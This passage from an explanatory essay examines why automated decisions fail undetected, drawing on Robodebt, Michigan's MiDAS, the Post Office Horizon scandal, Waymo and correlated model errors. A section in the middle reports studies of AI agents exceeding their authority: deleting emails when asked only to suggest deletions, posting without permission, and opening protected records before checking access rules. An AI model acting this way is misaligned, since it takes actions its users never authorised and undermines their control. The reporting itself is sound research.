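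Critics reply that a good average safety record does not excuse a company for still running cars with a known, dangerous fault. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed attempts to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, and roughly estimates that they do so perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo refused. Koopman argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

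The comparison with a person's licence is weaker than it looks, because the fleet drives two million miles a week, as much as nearly 8,000 average American drivers. A few dozen violations among that many people would not be surprising. Koopman's estimate of the rate would be much stronger evidence, but it is only a rough calculation. A proper comparison needs counts of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus and how often they passed it. Koopman's point about repetition is better. Only 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again, so a fine teaches most people to stop, while Waymo's cars all depend on the company to find the cause and correct it.

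Because Waymo's injury statistics exclude freeways and illegal passes that cause no collision, they provide very little evidence about these faults. Even without those exclusions, the cars could handle a rare situation badly for years while barely affecting the average.

The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six. If none of those 25 passes ended in a collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision is still about 11% per pass. The true risk is surely far lower, since the cars can detect and brake for a child while passing a bus, but 25 passes are too few to tell whether the cars were safe or lucky.

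Both sides can be right. The injury figures support letting Waymo operate, but given the repeated failures, critics have the stronger case on whether it should keep operating in the situations where its cars fail. California's restriction reflects this distinction by removing the cars from freeways and leaving them on city streets, where the evidence for them is strong. The drawback is that some passengers will drive themselves on the freeway instead.

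A restriction around school buses is harder to design because buses stop on ordinary streets. Koopman suggests using the online services that show where school buses are, or putting safety drivers in the cars. The restriction would not need to last long if the next correction works. To show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, or roughly one per car. It could record these encounters with safety drivers on board before telling a regulator that it had solved the problem.

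### Agents that finish the job and exceed their authority

An AI agent can also do what its user asked but cause problems in the process. Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete. The agent produces a good list, but it has already deleted some of the emails. It would still pass a test that checks only the list.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often this happens. They turned 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions into 286 tasks. Each task has a user instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum, but has not authorised it to post there.

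Each task ran in a simulated environment that left the forbidden actions technically possible, because being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to delete it. The agent could always complete the task without exceeding its authority. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but otherwise stayed silent. The experiment covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that runs a model and gives it tools), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

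Another AI model then judged each run twice. A run counted as complete if it met at least one of the completion criteria, and as exceeding authority if the agent took at least one of the listed actions. A person who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing these judgements agreed with all the completion verdicts and 97% of the authority verdicts.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst. The counts below come from the published totals, with the bottom row rounded.

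| | Stayed within authority | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 5,118 | 1,209 |
| Did not complete it | about 430 | about 105 |

About a fifth of the runs in each row exceeded authority, so whether an agent finished its task is almost no help in predicting whether it respected the user's limits. Across the 24 configurations, the rates of completion and of exceeding authority were uncorrelated. A company that measured only completion would report a success rate of 92%, but only 75% of runs both finished the task and stayed within authority.

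More reasoning effort and higher stakes made little difference to how often agents exceeded their authority. They did so in 19.3% of runs with low reasoning effort and 19.1% with high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures in a task led agents to exceed their authority more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%), so defences against attackers would miss much of the problem.

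Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. The rate is probably lower in routine work, because they built every task from a situation in which an agent had already overstepped, or from a variation on one, and each contains some pressure to do so again. On the other hand, the judge checked only for the listed actions, so it may have missed other oversteps. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, and an agent that works for a whole day has more opportunities to overstep.

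Agents that asked the user something before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not ask. The difference remained after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents doing office work, suggests that the order of an agent's steps matters. The agents looked something up before acting in more than 99% of runs. Yet in 32.8% of the runs where they lacked authority, they did something harmful before they had enough evidence to know whether it was allowed. Some models opened protected records before or while looking up the access rules. When the four strongest configurations lacked authority but gathered enough evidence first, they decided correctly at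 least 97% of the time. Those may have been the easier cases, but an organisation can still enforce the order by keeping records locked until the agent has checked the rules.

Agents currently seem to ask users too rarely before acting, although asking about everything would be tiresome, and people approve requests carelessly when they get too many. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, found 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 in which it asked unnecessarily. The true balance may be more even, because people are probably less likely to report an unnecessary question than a deleted folder. The study also found 498 cases of agents acting outside the scope of their task.

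## Why uniform execution is not evidence of correctness

A reliability record cannot expose a flaw in the rule that a system follows, and neither can the number of times the system has followed it. Yet an organisation whose automated decisions come under attack may answer that the computer treated everyone the same. Suppose the driver platform has blocked 10,000 accounts for needless detours, and a manager defends the blocks like this:

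1. The software applied the same rule in the same way to every driver.
2. It ran without a fault.
3. Therefore the blocks were right.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because neither premise concerns the content of the rule. If the rule ignores road closures, software that applies it flawlessly will block every driver who detoured around a closed bridge. If a court presumes that computers work properly, that presumption supports only the second premise. The manager could make the argument valid by adding the premise that the rule is correct, but the drivers dispute that premise.

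### Two rules with the same record

The manager could instead claim only that 10,000 identical executions make it more likely that the rule is right. A likelihood ratio tests such claims. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds.

A correct rule would compare the driver's route with the shortest route open at the time, while a wrong rule would compare it with the shortest route on the map. Software that works properly will apply either rule in the same way to all 10,000 drivers. The probability of uniform execution is 1 under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An auditor who gave the rule even odds of being right before any drivers were blocked should still give it even odds after all 10,000 have been.

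Uniform execution is good evidence that a system applies its rule reliably. If a failing memory chip corrupted one decision in 1,000 at random, the chance of 10,000 clean executions would be less than 0.005%, so a clean log nearly rules out such a chip. That makes the log useful to the platform's engineers, but it doesn't help them choose between the two rules.

To tell whether a system is applying the correct rule or a wrong one, someone has to check something that would differ between them. Suppose 99% of blocks are justified under the correct rule and 70% under the wrong one. An analyst picks 20 blocks at random, looks up which roads were open, and finds all 20 justified. The chance of that result is 82% under the correct rule and 0.08% under the wrong one. The likelihood ratio is about 1,000, which is far stronger evidence than 10,000 unchecked cases would provide.

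### How 10,000 decisions can amount to one test

Checked cases can still be near-identical, like the accounts in the driver platform's fraud rings. Statisticians allow for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*n* is the number of cases and *r* is the correlation between their errors. An error in one case gives no information about the others when *r* = 0, and the cases are either all correct or all wrong when *r* = 1. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large for correlated cases as for independent ones.

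| Correlation of errors, *r* | Effective sample size of 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding cases hardly helps once the correlation between them, *r*, is appreciable, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, a million cases provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. By the calculation behind the rule of three, ten independent cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%.

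Uniform execution is not evidence of correctness because a programmer writes the rule once and the system repeats it, including any mistake. For example, if the programmer of a rule about drivers' detours misunderstood what counts as needless, every run repeats that misunderstanding. Running the rule 10,000 times does not test whether the programmer understood it correctly.

Most wrong rules give the right result for some people, so *r* usually falls between the extremes. A single value of *r* is a crude summary when errors cluster, as they do with the detour rule, because it fails only near closed roads. Almost all blocks around one bridge are wrong, while blocks on the other side of town may be fine.

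### Robodebt's averaging rule

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, in a scheme known as Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces long extracts from the official inquiry's report. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wanted to recover overpayments from people who had under-reported their income. It knew what income each person had declared for each fortnight, while the tax office knew what employers had paid each person over a longer period, often a whole year.

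The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread a person's annual pay evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had declared for each one. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they did not, the department demanded repayment.

In a simplified example, a casual worker earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims a benefit for the other half. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

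| Each fortnight on benefit | Using actual pay | Using averaged pay |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit received | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The worker declared every dollar correctly and owes nothing, but the apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights comes to $5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, for a total of $6,435.

Deanna Amato, whose court case eventually ended the practice, was in much the same position. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes her evidence to the inquiry that she had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study on a student benefit. The system averaged her pay over the whole year.

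Before Robodebt, the department already matched tax records against declared income, and officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the discrepancy, asked employers for details. Robodebt automated most of this work and left the person to disprove the tax office's figure, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

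From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. In pilots the year before, only about 40% of people had made contact. Some of the others had moved house and never saw the letter, but the system still raised averaged debts against people who did not respond. By 27 January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through it. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, later estimated that the scheme had raised about $1.73 billion in debts against some 433,000 people.

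Robodebt sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted one job twice because the employer's name was written in two different ways. But even if engineers had fixed all these faults, the casual worker would still have received a demand for $6,435.

### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing in March gets help in March. An annual total cannot show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging annual income across fortnights might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

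After many press reports about false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and that its rules reflected the law's requirements. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal. But a debt can be accurate "based on the available information" only in the sense that the software divided the annual pay correctly.

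Robodebt also shows that the error correlation *r* can differ between two aspects of the same decisions. It was below 1 for the amount of the debts, since averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never varies, but it was 1 for their legal basis. If an average could not prove one person's debt, it could not prove anyone else's, so a single case was enough to test the legal basis of every debt.

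Tribunal members began to set debts aside for that reason. The department followed their instructions in the individual cases and gathered other evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's pay. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that an average was not enough to establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. In November the Federal Court declared the same in Amato's case, and the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

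The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. Its 57 recommendations included that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider creating a body to audit such systems. Disclosure would probably have exposed this rule quickly, because seeing the problem takes no technical skill. A Federal Court judge quoted in The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) said it should have been "obvious" that many welfare recipients do not earn a stable income, but he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

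The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. The other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, which makes the Ombudsman's clearance even weaker evidence.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts of $1.751 billion. It also settled a class action, which paid out about $112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new one for a further $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the number of registered claimants at about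 125,000, so the average is $3,800 each.

### What a second system adds

Agreement between two separately built systems is better evidence than one system's uniformity, because the two could have disagreed. How much better depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two systems with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both wrong:

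*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the chance if errors are independent, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two systems' errors on the same cases. (In the effective sample size, *r* was the correlation between one system's errors on different cases.) Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. Alone, the first system's answer has 9-to-1 odds of being right, and the last column shows how many times higher those odds are when the second system agrees.

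| Correlation, *ρ* | Both right | Both wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 3.7% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1 |

In the bottom row, the second system is wrong in exactly the same cases as the first, so its agreement is no more evidence of correctness than running the same program again.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system follows the majority. Engineers have long hoped that these programs would fail independently, in which case two good programs would very rarely fail on the same input.

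Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

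Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126, based on the published test statistic. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in pure mathematics but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. One explanation they considered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so many people get them wrong.

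Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of them described it inaccurately. The original paper acknowledged that the experiment covered one small program, and said that N-version programming might still be useful, though less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of the students. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the trial cases. Across a million tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected. The most common shared mistake appeared in all three programming languages. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given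 size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program, whose 10,469 failures made up over half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The other two members of a group could outvote the mistakes that only this program made, but voting could not remove mistakes that two members shared. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average.

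The gains from voting were also modest in a broader test. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent failures.

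### When AI models agree

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another, so it matters how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice would have given 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

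Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of that last effect, because accurate models would all give the true answer and be marked wrong. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain all of it, since Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when models rated job applications that people had also scored.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the effective sample size formula to calculate how many independent votes a panel of models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine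 independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of unanimous verdicts. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

The result was no better for legal questions, which usually have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

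Choosing a checker from a different company may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The two models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they were related.

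Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a statement such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and, separately, its opposite. A model that labels both true must be wrong about one of them. But a model that labels the false statement true and the true one false is consistent, so a consistency check can't distinguish it from a model that gets both right. Training a system to be consistent on such pairs removes the contradictions but can leave these errors in place.

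### The case for uniformity

Uniform decisions still have advantages. Most people would object if two drivers took the same detour past the same open bridge, but one lost their account and the other kept it because different analysts were on duty. Applying one rule to everybody leaves less room for favouritism and lets people know in advance how they will be treated.

Whether uniform execution is fair depends on whether the rule distinguishes between cases that should be treated differently. Robodebt produced the same result for a person who earned $1,000 every fortnight and a person who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest. The law required different results, so treating them the same was an error.

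Uniformity also reduces random variation between officials, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call noise in their 2021 book of that name. Mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so noise adds to it just as a consistent error does. Suppose officials calculate debts with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $300, while a program overstates every debt by $200. The officials' mean squared error is 90,000 and the program's is 40,000. By this measure the program is better, even though it never gets a debt right. If it overstated every debt by $400, its mean squared error would be 160,000 and the officials would be better.

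The gain depends on the program's consistent error being smaller than the noise it replaces. That can easily be true, as it seems to have been for most of the bail judges whose overrides did worse than the algorithm. The gain also depends on the variation really being noise, which it isn't always. Before Robodebt, officers could reach different results for two people with the same annual pay because they had found out when each had worked.

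Even an accurate rule can do harm if everybody uses it. When officials vary, a person who gets a bad result from one may get a better result from another. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms rank applicants with the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. That share would fall to about 0.3% if 20 firms ranked applicants at random, but it was still about 20% when 20 firms each picked an AI model at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument by Peng and Garg that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those with several offers can choose between them. But an average benefit does little for a good applicant whom the shared model misjudges.

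The best argument for uniformity may be that an organisation can correct a shared mistake all at once. When the Australian government stopped using income averaging, it could identify the people the rule had affected and refund them as a group. If hundreds of officials had each made their own mistakes, the government would have had to reopen every file.

One change to a uniform system can correct every case, but only if somebody finds the fault, has the authority to change the rule, and gets the change right. Waymo could update its whole fleet after its cars drove past stopped school buses, but the cars went on passing them. The Australian department had tribunal decisions explaining what was wrong with averaging income and kept the rule anyway. The government could have corrected it from the beginning of 2017, when the press was reporting many false debts, but didn't do so until November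 2019.

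## How automated errors stay hidden and how they are found

Many organisations rely on the people harmed by a faulty rule to point it out. If few people complain, managers tend to conclude that few had reason to complain. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how often people stay quiet when a decision about them is wrong.

On the driver platform, 150 of 1,000 blocks were wrong. Suppose 95% of the drivers who cheated never contest the block, and 60% of the honest drivers don't either, because they missed the message, found other work or expected nobody to listen. The uncontested blocks then include about 808 drivers who cheated and 90 honest drivers. About 10% of uncontested blocks are wrong, compared with 15% of all blocks, so a driver's silence is only weak evidence that the block was correct.

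### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Automated errors can stay hidden when the people affected don't appeal, as happened in Michigan. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. The agency accused 49,910 people, some of them more than once. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the cases, and in another 62,784 nobody appealed. The rates in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) imply that the agency reversed about 44,000, or 70%, of the unappealed fraud findings when it reviewed them.

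*The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026) describes how MiDAS worked, drawing on a federal appeals court's opinion in a lawsuit by claimants. The software compared what people had reported with records from employers and government agencies. It spread each quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay, so someone who worked one week and not the next could appear to have hidden income. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's account on a state website, without explaining which income was in dispute. A former claimant might not have opened that account for years. The agency could then treat anyone who answered wrongly or missed the ten-day deadline as having committed fraud.

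The penalty was four times the benefit, on top of repayment, so a person who had to repay $1,000 owed $5,000 in total. People had thirty days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, alleged that she learned of a 2014 accusation more than a year later, when the agency turned down a new application. The same unread message could therefore count first as a sign of guilt and later as apparent acceptance of the finding.

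The errors came to light mostly through people outside the agency. According to Bridge Michigan, Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants who later became the agency's director, exposed flaws in the system. A lawyer for claimants sued in 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting software issue fraud findings. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had not given accused people proper notice in 2014 (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). Federal officials, including the Michigan congressman Sander Levin, also raised concerns, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database.

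Working with the US Department of Labor, the agency then re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the software had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Levin had demanded a review of all the others. The agency finished one in August 2017, by which time it had also settled a federal lawsuit over the practice.

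The full review produced lower figures than the widely quoted 93%. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled. The investigators may have received a different kind of case, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much they helped. Even so, 44% is a high reversal rate for findings that an investigator had handled.

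These rates describe accusations of fraud, not errors about whether people were overpaid. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. That distinction matters a great deal to someone facing a penalty of four times the debt. The agency's own staff judged whether people had meant to cheat, and an outside reviewer might have judged some cases differently.

Two warning signs were visible earlier. Open Minds reports that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among those who didn't was probably lower than 92%, but a system whose findings fail that often on appeal needs an audit. The state's income from penalties and interest also rose from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. An agency that assumed its findings were right could see that rise as success.

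### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

Many people in Michigan didn't know about the accusation in time. In England, when the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed a shortfall at a local branch, the Post Office often treated it as theft and prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. These sub-postmasters knew they were accused, and many insisted that the software was at fault, but they could not prove it.

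The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon software. It counts only 90 convictions in the eleven years before that, so the average rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Sub-postmasters could have become far more dishonest, or the way the Post Office detected dishonesty could have changed. More active investigators could explain part of such a rise, but so could faulty software, and people could notice the rise without access to the program.

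The law made the fault harder to show in court. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament did so in 1999. Since 2000, courts have instead applied a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless someone shows that it may not have been (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). If the defence does so, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working.

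A sub-postmaster trying to rebut the presumption would have needed error logs, records of similar faults at other branches, or an expert with access to the program. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that such evidence is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system. The defendant could deny that any money was missing, but the main evidence on that point was the disputed figure.

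A system that is right nearly all the time can still be wrong in a large share of the cases that reach a court, so the presumption is weaker than the usual reliability of computers makes it seem. Suppose that in one month, managers steal from ten of 10,000 branches and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in ten others. It is right about 99.9% of the branches, yet half of the 20 shortfalls it reports are false. A prosecutor who looks only at branches with a reported shortfall is selecting the places where a fault would appear, so the system's general reliability is little evidence that it is right in a particular case.

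Parliament quashed convictions from the Horizon period by statute in May 2024. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords about a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998 and who did not receive the letter overturning her conviction until February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

Beamish has also campaigned over Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. When he first raised it, the Post Office had no information about the system, and campaigners had to piece the details together. When an error stays hidden for thirty years, the records needed to settle the matter can disappear. Fewer than 30 convictions are in question. In March 2026 the first was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

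### Where reform stands

The presumption is still in force. The government asked for views on it between January and April 2025 and still promises to summarise the responses "in due course". It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and to exclude what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. This distinction is hard to maintain. The government classed breathalyser readouts as recorded evidence, although a breathalyser calculates its figure from a sample, and that figure may be the main evidence of the crime.

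In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. According to the explanatory note published by the UK Parliament, prosecutors would have had to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable. By the time the Lords returned to the subject on 10 March, the plan was to change court procedure but keep the presumption. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could make a case "without having proper access to the system", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

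On 1 May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft amendments to the hearsay rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also note the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case with computer output, that the computer was working. This concern is serious because computer evidence appears in huge numbers of prosecutions, including those for routine driving offences. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and left the hearsay rules unchanged.

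A narrower duty would address Kidron's question and be much easier to meet. If a program's output is the main evidence that a crime happened at all, the law could require the prosecution to hand over the program's error logs and list of known faults without waiting for the defendant to show that something went wrong. Prosecutors would not have to certify every computer, and a sub-postmaster would at least have learned whether other branches had reported the same problem.

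### Outcomes that a decision prevents

Sometimes an error stays hidden even when everyone is honest and well informed, because the system's action prevents the outcome that would have exposed it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is the true outcome for a case, and the decision determines which cases get one.

Suppose a lender's software scores 1,000 loan applicants, accepts 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 570 repay, so the lender's records show a repayment rate of 95%. The lender has no repayment records for the other 400, because they never got a loan. Its records would be the same whether only 40 of them would have repaid, which would mean the software is doing well, or 300 would have, which would mean it turns away three good customers for every bad one.

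Retraining the software on past loans doesn't teach it to accept the kind of applicant it wrongly refuses, because the data contain no refused applicants who repaid. The data do include every borrower who defaulted, so the lender notices wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals, and will probably make the software stricter over time than it should be. The driver platform has the same problem, since a cheat it fails to block keeps making suspicious trips, while an honest driver it blocks makes no more trips.

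The bail researchers faced this problem with detained defendants and got around it by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. A fully automated lender cannot make that comparison because its software applies one threshold to everybody, which removes the variation that would have revealed the error.

The lender can restore some variation in its decisions by approving a few refused applicants at random. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 30 repay, its best estimate is that 75% of the refused group would repay, with a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 87%. This is enough to show that the threshold is far too strict. At $1,000 a loan, the ten defaults cost at most $10,000. Few courts could release high-risk defendants at random to find out whether they would harm anyone. Courts could randomize only near the threshold, where either decision might be reasonable, and the results would not apply to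 defendants far from it.

### What an override rate leaves open

An organisation that has reviewers also has a record of how often they override the system, and a low rate looks reassuring. It can be calculated from the error rate *e*, the catch rate *h* and the false-change rate *f*:

override rate = *h* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

The first part counts errors that reviewers fix, and the rest counts correct decisions they wrongly overturn. The organisation sees only the total, not the three quantities that determine it, so very different situations can produce the same total. Each row below gives 50 overrides in 10,000 decisions, a rate of 0.5%.

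| Situation | *e* | *h* | *f* | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, alert reviewers | 0.5% | 90% | 0.05% | 50 | 10 |
| Poor system, passive reviewers | 10% | 5% | 0% | 1,000 | 950 |
| Very good system, careless reviewers | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 10 | 60 |

The law firm DLA Piper also warns in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that an override rate near zero may indicate an excellent system or too much reliance on it. A high rate could likewise come from a poor system or from reviewers who interfere too much.

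A change in the override rate is somewhat more informative than the rate itself. If overrides double the week after a software update, and the reviewers and their instructions are the same, the update is the most likely cause. But if the update introduces a kind of error that reviewers miss, the rate won't change.

### Random audits and planted errors

To separate the three quantities, the organisation has to measure at least two of them some other way. A random audit measures *e*. An auditor picks decisions at random, whether or not anyone complained, and works out the right answer for each from source records, which exist independently of the system's conclusion.

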